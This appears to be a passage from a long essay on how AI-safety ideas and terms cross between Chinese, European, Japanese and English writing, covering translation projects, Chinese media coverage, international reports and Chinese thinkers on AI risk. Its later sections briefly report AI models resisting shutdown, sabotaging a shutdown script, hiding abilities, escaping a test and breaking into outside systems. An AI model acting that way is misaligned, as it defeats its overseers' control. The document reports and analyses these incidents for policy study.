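| *sécurité* | Safety or security | Either | Depends on the field |
| *sûreté* | Safety or security | Either | Often the reverse of *sécurité* |
| *alignement* | Lining up | Alignment | Can suggest political loyalty |
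| 安全性 (*anzensei*) | Safety as a property | Safety | Narrower than the English name of the field |
| アラインメント (*arainmento*) | The English word in Japanese script | Alignment | Means little to outsiders, and has two spellings |

The European Union's AI Act is useful for comparing European terms because every language version has equal legal force. It defines systemic risk partly by harm to "public health, safety, public security". The German text uses *Sicherheit* for "safety" and *öffentliche Sicherheit* for "public security", so only an adjective separates the two. German engineers add words to distinguish the meanings. *Funktionale Sicherheit* is the safety of a machine that must not fail dangerously, and *Informationssicherheit* is protection against data theft. Without such a qualifier, *KI-Sicherheit* in a headline can mean either "AI safety" or "AI security".

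The French text of the same definition uses *sûreté* for "safety" and *sécurité publique* for "public security", but the Act's first article uses *sécurité* for "safety" when it refers to protecting health and safety. Usage is also inconsistent across other fields. In the nuclear industry, *sûreté* means preventing accidents and *sécurité* includes protection against sabotage, while in aviation *sécurité* concerns accidents and *sûreté* concerns hijacking. AI engineers who came from these two industries could misunderstand each other even if each used both words correctly by the standards of their old field.

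French seems to be settling on *sécurité* for AI safety. The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute is officially the *Institut canadien de la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle*, and France's institute, founded in 2025, also has *sécurité* in its name. *Alignement* translates "alignment" directly, and the French version of the AI Act uses it for alignment with human intent. French speakers also know the word from politics, as in the non-aligned countries of the Cold War, so a newspaper reader might reasonably think an "aligned" AI has taken a political side. Germans often keep the English word or use *Ausrichtung*, which is also the everyday term for the direction of a company or a policy.

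Japan's AI Safety Institute transliterates the English word "safety" in its Japanese name, as セーフティ (*sēfuti*). Its guide to evaluating AI safety, published in Japanese and English, defines AIセーフティ as a state that combines fairness, privacy, security, transparency and other properties, including safety in the ordinary sense, 安全性. The English version uses "safety" for both the whole and the part. A Japanese search for 安全性 would miss some of what the institute means by AI safety and return many results about cars and medicines.

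Japanese has also borrowed the word "alignment", but writers spell it both アラインメント and アライメント, and a search for one may not find the other. The second spelling is also used for the wheel alignment of cars.

### When specialists can cope

Specialists already know that *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security". CSET explains the word in a footnote, Concordia and Ding write "safety/security" where the Chinese is ambiguous, and anyone who reads Chinese can check the original. English speakers are also inconsistent in how they use the two words. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), the minister responsible, told Parliament that the new name better reflected its focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. Concordia, however, treats help with making chemical and biological weapons as a safety problem.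 If a Chinese journalist used *anquan* for both "safety" and "security", the institute's old and new names would be the same, and the journalist would have to explain the change.

This objection holds for a specialist reading one document closely with the original to hand, but less well for conversations, even between experts. American and Chinese specialists have met since 2019 in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security run by the Brookings Institution and the Tsinghua centre. They found early on that without shared definitions they couldn't understand each other as precisely, according to the transcript of an event at Brookings (2025). Each side then wrote its own glossary, and the American one, Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), came out almost five years after the talks began. At a later session in Munich, the two sides proposed 20 more terms about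 AI risk and defined nine, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow who took part, told China Daily that comparing definitions helped participants find where their views of the risks differed. For some terms, the difference was small. The American definition of controllability covers managing a system's decision-making and its output, so it is nearly as broad as the Chinese usage. Other definitions would surprise English speakers too. Brookings' definition of existential risk includes an event that makes half the world's infrastructure unusable "immediately, but not necessarily permanently". Humanity could recover from that, so it would not count under the usual definition, which requires extinction or a permanent loss.

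The objection fails for people who never see the original. A journalist who works from a press release, an analyst who counts search results and an official who reads a machine-translated summary all get one English word and no footnote. The Chinese and American heads of state agreed in May 2026 to start a government dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), so more officials are likely to be in this position now. Translators could help these readers by printing 安全 in brackets wherever the choice between "safety" and "security" affects the meaning. CSET's translation of the standard already does this for less important terms, such as the Chinese for "person in charge".

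## How ideas cross between languages

Someone has to decide that a document is worth translating before a translator can choose between "safety" and "security". Writing on AI risk crosses between languages mainly through specialist translators who work into English, journalists and bloggers who summarise English essays for readers elsewhere, machine translation, and international reports and meetings. Each route has different people choosing what gets through, and each loses different things.

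### A few translators into English

English-language readers depend heavily on four small projects to learn what people write in Chinese about AI risk. Two are newsletters, Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. The other two come from research centres in Washington, Georgetown's CSET and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), which runs the translation project Interpret: China.

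ChinAI is mostly the work of one person. Ding explains in *ChinAI Newsletter* that it is based on the assumption that the people best placed to explain Chinese AI are often Chinese people writing in Chinese. In some issues he lists recent articles and reports and translates the one readers vote for. Readers can choose only from his list, and most of them presumably cannot read the documents they are voting on. Reletter's directory entry, *ChinAI Newsletter*, lists 364 issues over eight years, or about 45 a year, and hundreds of paid subscribers. Only some of those issues deal with safety, because the newsletter covers all of Chinese AI.

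In early 2026, readers of ChinAI (2026) voted for Ding to cover an announcement that CAICT, the government research institute, was starting a new round of safety tests. The announcement had few details, so Ding wrote instead about a 40-page report that CAICT had published the previous November. CAICT had tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, and rated two high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". The report also covered a finding by Peking University researchers that a short prompt about paths in a tree could trap DeepSeek's R1 model in endless reasoning.

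Ding had read only half of the report when he wrote about it. He also corrected his conclusion from the previous summer that CAICT's benchmark had narrowed over time and now focused largely on hallucination. He had missed its detailed tests of models that write code, and English readers who relied on him had the wrong impression for more than six months. He made this mistake even though he reads Chinese and has followed the benchmark since it began, because one person cannot read everything.

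CSET translates laws, standards and policy papers in full, and its staff choose them mainly for American policymakers. Ben Murphy is the credited editor of many of the translations. Careful translation takes time, and CSET's version of the standard with the 31 risks appeared 13 months after the original and six months after the standard took effect.

*Chinese Assessments of AI*, which CSIS published in April 2024, illustrates how much depends on the choice of documents. In it, Arcesati and Creemers comment on four translations: a journal article on ChatGPT and national security, a CAICT white paper on AI-generated content, remarks by a vice-minister of science, and the official summary of a government meeting on rural development. The white paper dates from September 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Creemers concludes that the four documents together outline China's approach to advanced technologies.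 The dangers that he and Arcesati discuss include undesirable political content, leaks of government data, mass unemployment and American dominance, but not loss of control.

A month later, Concordia published its list of Chinese research groups that work on frontier safety. Both accounts could be accurate, because CSIS had picked policy documents and Concordia had looked for safety research. But someone who read only the CSIS selection might reasonably have concluded that hardly anyone in China worried about losing control of AI. Concordia wants China and the West to cooperate on safety, so its newsletter is more likely to feature a professor who fears loss of control than one who finds the idea silly.

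Readers who don't know Chinese have little protection against such choices. In 2024 ChinAI recommended a 32-page reading list on China and AI. Its compilers included many English sources because they expected few readers to be comfortable in Chinese. They advised people without knowledge of Chinese or experience of China to be wary of forming strong views from the list.

All four projects concentrate on China, probably as much because of rivalry as because of the quality of the ideas. American officials and funders want to know what a competitor is planning. CSET occasionally translates from other languages, but nobody seems to produce a newsletter like ChinAI for German, French or Japanese writing on AI. An original argument about AI risk in Japanese is therefore less likely to be translated than a routine Chinese white paper.

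### Chinese summaries of Western essays

Many more people carry ideas from English into Chinese than from Chinese into English. For *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026), Calvin Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical, studied 61 mainland Chinese sources that discussed four recent essays on advanced AI. The sources included news articles, posts on the social network WeChat and threads on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site.

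| Essay | Subject | Chinese sources | Likely readership | Sources that mention US–China competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Adolescence of Technology" (Dario Amodei) | Risks of powerful AI and how to defend against them | Over 20 | Over 1 million | 18% |
| "AI 2027" (Daniel Kokotajlo and others) | An American and Chinese race to superintelligence | Over 20 | Over 1 million | 60% |
| "Situational Awareness" (Leopold Aschenbrenner) | The case for keeping the United States ahead | 13 | Hundreds of thousands | – |
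| "Superintelligence Strategy" (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang) | How states might deter each other from building superintelligence | 6 | Hundreds of thousands | – |
| All four | | 61 | | 43% |

Editors at technology accounts and financial news sites choose most of what gets covered, and they work fast. AI Era, a WeChat account with millions of followers, summarised the essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, the day after he published it. Newsworthiness strongly influences their choices. "Situational Awareness" had a second wave of coverage about a year after it came out, because Aschenbrenner's hedge fund had done well. State media took little interest, although the state-owned outlet The Paper picked up two of the essays.

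About 52 of the 61 sources (85 per cent) took no position on what they described. Duff reads this as serious and sympathetic engagement, and some of it clearly was. One Zhihu user, for example, compared humanity to passengers discussing dinner in a car whose front wheels have already left the cliff. But a writer can also be neutral because they are just reporting an essay as news. The figure is good evidence that Chinese readers can find fair accounts of Western arguments, but weaker evidence that the arguments persuade them.

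The sources were most likely to leave out the material about China. Only 43 per cent mentioned competition between the United States and China, although it is a central theme of all four essays. The overall figure implies that about half of the 19 sources on the last two essays in the table did. A headhunting firm's translation of Amodei's essay replaced "CCP", for the Chinese Communist Party, with "large state entities". AI Era shortened the timeline in "AI 2027" by removing everything about China. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial news provider, translated nearly all of Amodei's essay but dropped the paragraph that named the Party as a threat.

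The translation kept Amodei's general warning that authoritarian governments could misuse AI, but its readers would not learn that his example was their own government. So they would probably struggle to see why someone so worried about safety wants the United States to stop selling advanced chips to China.

Duff thinks individual writers and editors made these cuts, since the original essays are freely available in China and some sources discussed the passages on China openly. Self-censorship probably explains many of the cuts, and others may be due to readers being more interested in technology than in geopolitics. Without a comparison with English summaries, the percentages can't separate the two. A 500-word English article about "The Adolescence of Technology" might also leave out China, since the essay covers many other dangers. An innocent explanation is less likely for the paragraph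 missing from Wall Street News, because the translator kept everything else and so was not short of space.

### Who reads whom

People who follow Chinese AI have long said that Chinese researchers know far more about English-language work than English-speaking researchers know about Chinese-language work. According to The China Project's *Hype and reality in Chinese artificial intelligence* (2019), Ding observed that most Chinese researchers can read English, and that nearly all major Western research appears in Chinese immediately. TechNode's *China Tech Talk 76* (2019) notes that Andrew Ng, former chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, had made the same point years earlier. On a McKinsey podcast, presenter Michael Chui said that very few Western practitioners keep up with Chinese-language work, even when it is public.

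These are the impressions of well-placed people, and they are not fully independent because Ding was the guest on both programmes. His observation also dates from 2019, when machine translation was much worse.

Citations are better evidence. Pradier and colleagues found that the researchers they studied cite almost only English documents, even in countries that publish a lot in other languages. The Chinese readership of the four essays fits this pattern. "AI 2027" probably reached over a million people in Chinese within about a year, and it is hard to think of a Chinese essay on AI risk that has reached a tenth as many in English. Few English-speaking AI safety researchers have heard of Zhao Tingyang's essay, for instance.

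Nobody has yet measured both directions in the same way. A fair test would take four Chinese essays on AI risk that were as prominent in China as Amodei's was in the United States, count the English articles about each one, and check what those articles left out. News about DeepSeek's latest model should not count, because it tells English readers little about what Chinese people think of the risks. English summaries could well have their own typical omissions. For example, an American journalist might keep a Chinese author's criticism of Beijing and cut the praise.

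Chinese scholars can also reach English speakers directly by speaking English. In April 2026, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi appeared on a panel about existential risk hosted by the American senator Bernie Sanders. Duff describes a widely republished Chinese commentary on the event that concentrated on Sanders's concerns and his proposals for a treaty, even though two leading Chinese academics were on the panel.

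English speakers are more likely than Chinese speakers to unknowingly repeat work published in the other language. A researcher in Boston usually can't check whether someone has already published an idea in Chinese, while a researcher in Beijing who reads English can check the English literature.

Ideas that enter Chinese from other languages may influence policy as well as opinion. Duff cites research by Matt Sheehan suggesting that Chinese academics, journalists and company researchers follow foreign debates about AI and bring them into the drafting of regulations. If that is right, an idea from English can appear in a Chinese regulation and then return to English in a CSET translation. A reader might mistake it for evidence that the two countries had reached the same conclusion independently.

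### Seventeen languages for $45

Machine translation lets readers choose for themselves what to read. One volunteer had Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, translate "Keep the Future Human", a long essay on AI safety, into 17 languages, including Mandarin, Arabic and Latvian. The experiment cost about $45, or $2.65 per language.

Speakers of four of the languages gave their opinions of the translations. A Polish reader found the translation good overall and quite readable, but noticed that the model had confused closing the gates *to* artificial general intelligence (AGI) with closing them *before* it arrives. Since the essay argues that people should not build AGI, that mistake affects its main point. A French reader thought the content was all there but the prose was lifeless. A Greek reader called the translation accurate but too literal, with English idioms translated word for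 word. The volunteer, who speaks Dutch, largely agreed about the Dutch version. The other 13 translations got only a critique from another AI model.

Technical terms caused much of the trouble. For "alignment", the model's Polish translation used a word that means levelling a surface or balancing an account. Polish speakers interested in AI safety had already settled on a different word after a long debate. The Danish version switched between the English term and a Danish one. The essay also redefines AGI as a combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. This works in French, where the three words also start with A, G and I, but not in Dutch or Polish.

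Cut-off translations could do more harm, because a reader who does not know the original cannot tell that the last page of an argument is missing. Some languages need more tokens, the small units of text that a model processes, so several translations hit the output limit and lost parts of the text. The limit was easy to raise.

In 2025, Hannah Kleidermacher and James Zou of Stanford University used language models to translate journal articles into 28 languages. A model then wrote comprehension questions based on each original and tried to answer them from the translation, scoring 95.9 per cent on average. Because a model both set and answered the questions, the score may miss errors that only a specialist would notice. Kleidermacher and Zou also translated papers by 15 researchers into those researchers' native languages. The researchers found the translations accurate, but a third of them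 thought that many technical terms should have stayed in English. These researchers' opinions are more convincing than the model's score, though there were only 15 of them.

A small translation error can seriously distort writing about risk. ChinAI translated an essay by a Chinese translator who had tested the English phrase "limited evidence" on Google Translate and ChatGPT in or before early 2024. Both produced Chinese that meant there was evidence, with some limits. In an academic paper, she points out, the phrase usually means that the evidence is too weak to support the conclusion. Reports on AI risk often use such phrases, so the same mistake could turn "we do not know" into "there are signs". Today's models are much better and would probably translate the phrase correctly, but someone who reads only the translation cannot easily check.

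### Knowing what to look for

Translation is now so cheap that price is seldom the reason English readers miss something. Translating 10,000 Chinese documents as long as the essay, at $2.65 each, would cost about $26,500, which a small charity could afford. Someone who then spent 15 minutes on each would need 2,500 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work, and most of the documents would be routine.

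An AI agent can do much of that first reading too. A researcher in London could tell one to search Chinese websites every week and report anything new on loss of control. She would still have to choose the sources and search terms, and explain what counts as new, which requires knowing the English literature well. If the agent discarded an important paper, she would be unlikely to find out.

Some of the material is also hard to access, as ETO found with Chinese publication data, and translation tools do not help with articles that readers outside China cannot download. Chinese institutes publish many of their announcements on WeChat, which Western search engines mostly do not cover.

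The World Health Organization missed the Chinese bird flu papers because it did not know they existed, so cheaper translation would not have helped. Ding made the same kind of mistake about the CAICT benchmark, even though he did not need a translation.

Cheap translation is most useful once someone has pointed to a document. A reader who hears about a Japanese report can now read it the same afternoon, while in 2015 she would have had to pay a translator or find a friend who read Japanese. Short tips and lists of titles with one-line descriptions are therefore more valuable now. A newsletter that listed 50 documents a week might help English readers more than one that translated a single document well.

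### Two international reports in English

International reports could in principle bring in ideas from every language, because people from many countries work on them. Twenty-nine countries nominated advisers to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, and 18 of them do not have English as an official language. The United States is not among the 29. For the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Casper and Mindermann drew on participants in a May 2026 meeting. Chinese organisations had a large part in running the meeting, supplying five of the 14 steering committee members, including the heads of Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia.

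| | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2026 Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Contributors | Over 100 experts, with advisers from 29 countries | Over 100 people from 13 countries |
| People from Chinese organisations who helped write it | 1 of 33 writers | 2 of 7 writing coordinators |
| Chinese companies involved | None among the 18 industry reviewers | Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei and others |
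| Language | English | English |
| References to work in other languages | None in a run of 93 | None of 273 in the main report, 18 of 124 in its companion |

The *International AI Safety Report* has 33 writers, who decide what evidence goes in and are a narrower group than its advisers. About six worked for organisations in France, Germany, the Netherlands or China, and most of the others were in Britain or North America. The advisers commented on a draft, and the writers used their comments where they thought it appropriate. An adviser from Brazil could point out a study in Portuguese that the draft had missed, but the writer judging it probably would not read Portuguese.

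References 62 to 154 are all to works in English. They include Chinese research published in English, such as DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model. These references support the background chapter on how AI systems work, where English sources are most likely. The references for the chapters on jobs or influence campaigns would be a better test of how much the report relies on English sources.

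The Singapore Consensus came with a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The companion report is the only one of these documents with many sources in another language. Of its 124 references, 18 have Chinese titles, each with an English translation. Seven come from government agencies and standards committees, six from companies, four from CAICT and an industry alliance, and one from a news site. None is a journal or conference paper. Five of the 18 are about OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, and include warnings that two Chinese government bodies issued in March 2026.

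This division reflects what people usually publish in English. The main report is about technical research, so it could cite the Fudan team's papers on self-replication without citing anything in Chinese. The companion report is about rules and everyday practice, where the important documents are in Chinese. Concordia's staff, who work in Chinese and coordinated some of the writing, probably helped find them. The languages the writers read seem to matter more than which countries attend, since no cited title is in Japanese or Korean, although both countries' AI safety institutes took part.

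Even when a reference has an English title, a reader who wants to know what the Chinese agencies warned about still has to open the page and translate it, although machine translation makes that easy. For that reader, the companion report is rather like the list of titles a newsletter could provide, except that it came out four months after the warnings and may not appear again for a year.

### Summaries out, less coming in

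The British government's page for the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) lists official translations of the executive summary in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish, the official languages of the United Nations other than English. They appeared on 18 February 2025, nearly three weeks after the report and a week after the Paris summit that discussed it. The page listed no German, Japanese, Korean or Portuguese version. Because only the summary was translated, people who could not read English had no official version of the evidence behind the report's conclusions.

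Specialists abroad do not wait for translations. Liu and Yuan's review, *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (2026), appeared on 24 February 2026, within weeks of the report's release. They wrote it for a centre on AI governance at Fudan University. They evidently read English well, so their review suggests that the report reached Chinese experts but is little evidence that it reached anyone else.

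Casper and Mindermann acknowledge that contributors from only some parts of the world drafted the report in English, and that 6.8 billion people have no part in the conversation because they do not use generative AI. Translating the finished report would not solve this, because its writers have already chosen the questions.

The aim of such reports also makes them likely to miss unfamiliar ideas. The Singapore Consensus is meant to record what researchers agree on. Its companion treats a safety practice as better supported if several organisations have adopted or recommended it independently, which is a sensible way to choose advice for companies. But an idea known only to people who read Korean will have few supporters elsewhere, however good it is. These reports are therefore useful for learning what experts in China and the West have in common, but they are a poor way to find out what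 only one side has noticed.

Few people connect the two languages, and the same people also work on many of the publications. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia was one of the writers of the *International AI Safety Report* and a writing coordinator for the Singapore Consensus. Scott Singer, Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest wrote the study of China's answer to the AI safety institutes. Singer also helped to write the *International AI Safety Report*, Elmgren contributed to the Singapore Consensus, and Guest supervised the research on Chinese media coverage. They are well informed, and it helps that they know each other's work. But if all of them overlooked a debate in Chinese law journals, a reader who followed the newsletters, the media studies and the international reports could find no mention of it in any of them and take that as confirmation that the debate didn't exist.

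## AI risk in Chinese-language writing

One of the few Chinese essays on AI risk to reach English readers at length did so by chance. Its author, Zhao Tingyang, is a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. In 2018 a friend sent the essay to Jeffrey Ding, a graduate student at Oxford who was working with the Future of Humanity Institute. Ding had never heard of Zhao, but a professor of political philosophy told him that Zhao was very influential in China. Ding devoted an issue of his ChinAI newsletter, *The Bostrom of China?*, to the essay. The newsletter links to the translation as a Google Doc, so a search of an academic index would probably not find it.

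### Zhao Tingyang's worries and conditions

Zhao's four near-term worries are a paradox about self-driving cars, unemployment, alienation between people, and AI weapons. Writers in English had discussed all four subjects before 2018. Zhao distinguishes his car paradox from the trolley problem, the thought experiment about diverting a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five. Research in English had also gone further than the trolley problem. In 2016 Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues reported that people wanted other people's cars to sacrifice a passenger to save several pedestrians, but would rather buy a car that protected its passengers. Keynes had warned of "technological unemployment" in 1930, Sherry Turkle had described machines coming between people in *Alone Together* (2011), and AI researchers had signed an open letter against autonomous weapons in 2015.

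Zhao's argument that Marx failed to predict high technology is more unusual, although Paul Mason had already gone back to Marx in *PostCapitalism* (2015). Mason gives Marx more credit for foresight than Zhao does.

Zhao treats superintelligence as an existential risk, as Nick Bostrom had in 2014, and sets three conditions for making it safe. One is boundless energy, for example from extremely efficient solar power, so that people and machines do not compete for resources. The American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro described that competition in 2008, arguing that a machine with almost any goal would seek more resources. His argument also counts against Zhao's remedy, because if more energy always helps a machine achieve more of its goal, no supply will be enough. Abundance would help only with machines whose goals require a limited amount of energy. That may be why English-language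 writers seldom propose abundant energy as a safety measure.

Zhao also wants engineers to build in a kind of bomb that destroys an AI system if it tries to modify its own programming. Bostrom's book describes a similar device, a tripwire that shuts a system down when it shows signs of dangerous activity. Zhao's trigger is narrower and easier to define, but AI companies would now find it hard to accept. The Chinese company Zhipu, for example, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

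As the last condition, Zhao calls for a new kind of politics based on *tianxia* (天下, "all under heaven"), an old Chinese idea of a world order that includes everyone. In 2006, Bostrom had described a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making body at the top. A singleton could be a democracy, a dictatorship or a machine, while Zhao's order has to serve the whole world to be legitimate. Zhao had already set out his theory in English, in a 2006 journal article. The political scientist William Callahan replied in 2008 that *tianxia* could turn out to be a new form of Chinese dominance. The new idea in Zhao's 2018 essay was that people might need *tianxia* to survive superintelligence.

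### Scientists on control and self-improvement

Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit laboratory. According to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, he wrote in 2015 that he saw no fundamental barrier to a "superbrain" that would improve itself and run indefinitely. He hoped that it would be less narrow-minded than people and that humanity could merge into its evolution, but admitted that it might be a devil rather than an angel. Both his hope and his fear have counterparts in English-language writing. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had welcomed machines as humanity's heirs in *Mind Children* (1988).

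In 2021 Huang and six co-authors published one of the first substantial Chinese discussions of the risks of AGI. They identified three sources of danger: models that people cannot interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and "uncontrollability of consciousness". Logogram considers this classification close to an earlier Western one and finds parts of the paper confused. For example, Huang and colleagues recommend evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give AGI human values, but in the next paragraph they call the same task extremely difficult.

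Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University is one of the founders of AI research in China. He told a conference in 2022 that people had expected to lose control of robots only when the robots' intelligence approached their own, but had already lost control while machines were still rudimentary. He also thinks that machines cannot become intelligent if they obey people completely. Norbert Wiener made that argument in a 1960 essay, writing that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together".

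In 2018 Zhou Zhihua, a machine learning researcher at Nanjing University, went further than most by arguing in the China Computer Federation's magazine that serious researchers should not work on strong AI (machines with minds like ours), even if it is possible. Bill Joy had called in 2000 for scientists to give up some technologies, including intelligent robots.

Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences is better known abroad. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes his warning that a superintelligence may see people as people see ants. Zeng asks why a superintelligence should be kind to humans if humans are unkind to other forms of life, and concludes that human behaviour is the main obstacle to the two living together. English-language writers usually use the ant comparison to show that a machine could destroy people without hating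 them. Writers on animal welfare make arguments similar to Zeng's in English, but they are a small part of the AI safety debate.

### Fang Binxing's four rules

Fang Binxing, an engineer often called the father of China's internet censorship system, gave a talk in November 2026 on agents that exceed their authority. 光明网's *如何给智能体划边界？* (2026) ("How should we set boundaries for agents?"), a report on the site of the state newspaper *Guangming Daily*, summarises the talk. Fang sees no evidence that AI is conscious, but he does not think an agent needs to be conscious to exceed its authority. His argument, which is close to Omohundro's, is that an agent that gives its goal more weight than its constraints will treat rules and human intervention as obstacles and try to get round them.

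Fang blames reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results. He thinks older training based on a loss function, a measure of error, keeps a model to a proper process. This contrast is oversimplified, since a loss function usually measures only how far a model's output is from the target. English-speaking researchers make a more useful distinction between rewarding each step of a model's reasoning and rewarding only the final answer.

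He proposes four rules for AI systems:

- They may plan for themselves, but not rewrite their ultimate goals.
- They may improve themselves, but not approve their own evolution.
- They may use resources, but not start a self-sustaining cycle of expansion.
- They may use tools, but not widen their own permissions.

Under Zhao's condition, an AI system that modified itself would destroy itself. Fang would allow self-modification if people approved it, which is much more realistic for today's companies. Chinese and Western scientists had already agreed on nearly the same rule in Beijing in March 2024, when they declared that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. They published the declaration in English, so English readers already had access to a close equivalent of Fang's second rule.

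### Loss of control as a medium-to-low priority

CAICT, a government research institute, published a 58-page report on AI safety in November 2025. According to *AI Safety in China*, Concordia's newsletter, the report accepts that AGI could become self-aware and escape control but ranks this as a "medium-low priority" for governance. It assesses each risk by its severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology.

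| Priority | Severity | Likelihood | Maturity | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | Risk already present in current systems | None given |
| Medium | Relatively low | High | High | Chatbots that leak data in certain industries |
| Medium-low | Very high | Low in the near term | Low | Self-awareness and loss of control in AGI |
| Low | Limited in some cases | – | Still at proof of concept in some cases | AI in emerging fields |

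An immature technology is unlikely to do harm soon, so ranking risks by both likelihood and maturity counts against distant dangers twice. Ranking them by expected harm could give a different order. To use invented numbers, if loss of control would do 10,000 times as much damage as a data leak but was 100 times less likely, its expected harm would be 100 times greater. Still, officials who can deal with only a few risks this year may reasonably start with those already causing harm. CAICT also recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control.

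English speakers have had the same argument for years. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu, compared fearing killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. People who shared Nick Bostrom's concerns replied that preparations could take decades.

The report's evidence for AI self-awareness is thin. It cites AI agents that talked to each other in a non-human language, but computers routinely exchange data in forms people cannot read. The report also leaves out chemical, biological and nuclear risks, which surprised Concordia because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed them. In the report's comparison of safety tests, foreign tests concentrate more on frontier risks and malicious intentions, and Chinese tests more on compliance with the country's laws, policies and values.

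Some Chinese scholars want the state to prepare for the worst case now. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argued in a Chinese journal that the State Council, China's cabinet, should have the power to suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI technologies. He called this a "safety valve" and wanted strict conditions on its use to prevent abuse. He cited leading AI scientists' warnings about superintelligence. Proposals for emergency powers to halt AI are common in English, but English readers could not have worked out from them which Chinese body should hold the power, how it would fit into Chinese law, or that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether the country needs a general AI law. Concordia's summary gave them some of this information.

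### What the regulator's framework added in 2026

Loss of control has become more prominent in each version of China's official AI safety framework. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) came out on 14 September. The committee drafted it with help from research institutes and companies, under the guidance of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 released") on 新华网, the state news agency Xinhua's website. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes the warnings in the first two versions.

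| Version | What it says about loss of control |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2024 | Future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power |
| 2.0, September 2025 | This could follow a sudden leap in intelligence; preventing loss of control becomes a principle |
| 3.0, September 2026 | Models have reportedly refused to shut down, hidden their abilities and broken into outside systems |

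Version 3.0 says that AI already shows a "self-accelerating" trend, as algorithms learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. It calls for people to watch whether the technology's speed and direction will go beyond what humans can foresee and control, and for research towards agreed rules on catastrophic risks.

They attribute the incidents to industry reports that they do not name. At least two of the incidents closely resemble ones first described in English. Palisade Research, an American organisation, reported in 2025 that an OpenAI model had sabotaged a script meant to shut it down. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

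A Western safety institute probably would not have written some other parts of the framework. One safety risk it lists is that "certain countries" use export controls to cut off the supply of chips, software and services. It also faults closed models for safety rules that outsiders cannot easily audit, and open models for safety rules that users can remove.

TC260 printed a full English translation of the framework in the same document as the Chinese, but the translation is inconsistent. The official translators render 衍生, the term for the category of risk that includes loss of control, as "secondary" in one heading and "derivative" in another. Someone who searched for only one of these words could miss either the risks or the measures against them.

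The framework is guidance rather than law. Regulators can still use it as a standard for judging companies, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng said in a state television interview republished by 杭州网 as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) ("AI safety governance, upgraded again!"). China's ability to test models may lag behind the framework. *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) ("What Framework 3.0 focuses on"), on the state radio site 央广网, reported that Wang Zhiwei, an official at one of the regulator's technical centres, said the country still lacked regular professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails.

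### Development, safety and a "global public good"

The stock phrase "development and *anquan*" leaves open which of the two matters more. In one sentence of the new framework, TC260 gives them equal weight, calls innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) and makes preventing risk the starting point and ultimate aim. An official could quote that sentence just as easily to speed up a project as to stop it. Britain took a similar position in 2023 when it called its policy paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*.

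The meaning of "AI safety" in Chinese policy documents has widened. In 2024 the Party leadership called for an "AI safety supervision and regulation system" in the section of a major policy decision on public security and public safety. According to an interview published by China Media Project, this was the first document at such a high level to use "AI safety" to mean public safety rather than content control.

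Another official phrase describes AI safety as a "global public good". Economists use the term for something, such as the eradication of a disease, that benefits every country whether or not it helped to pay. Governments tend to spend too little on these goods because each hopes that others will pay. Dong (2025), in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, uses the Chinese phrase in a more political sense, to mean that a few countries should not monopolise decisions about risk. Chinese and Western scientists also used the English phrase to describe AI safety in a joint statement from Venice in September 2024.

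Dong, a fellow at Tsinghua University, argues that countries and companies define AI risk to suit themselves. Americans emphasise existential risk from frontier models, which makes their technology companies essential partners in controlling it, while Europeans emphasise ethics and extend their expertise in regulation. She applies the same reasoning to China, whose phrase challenges Western dominance. She made the argument in English, in China Daily.

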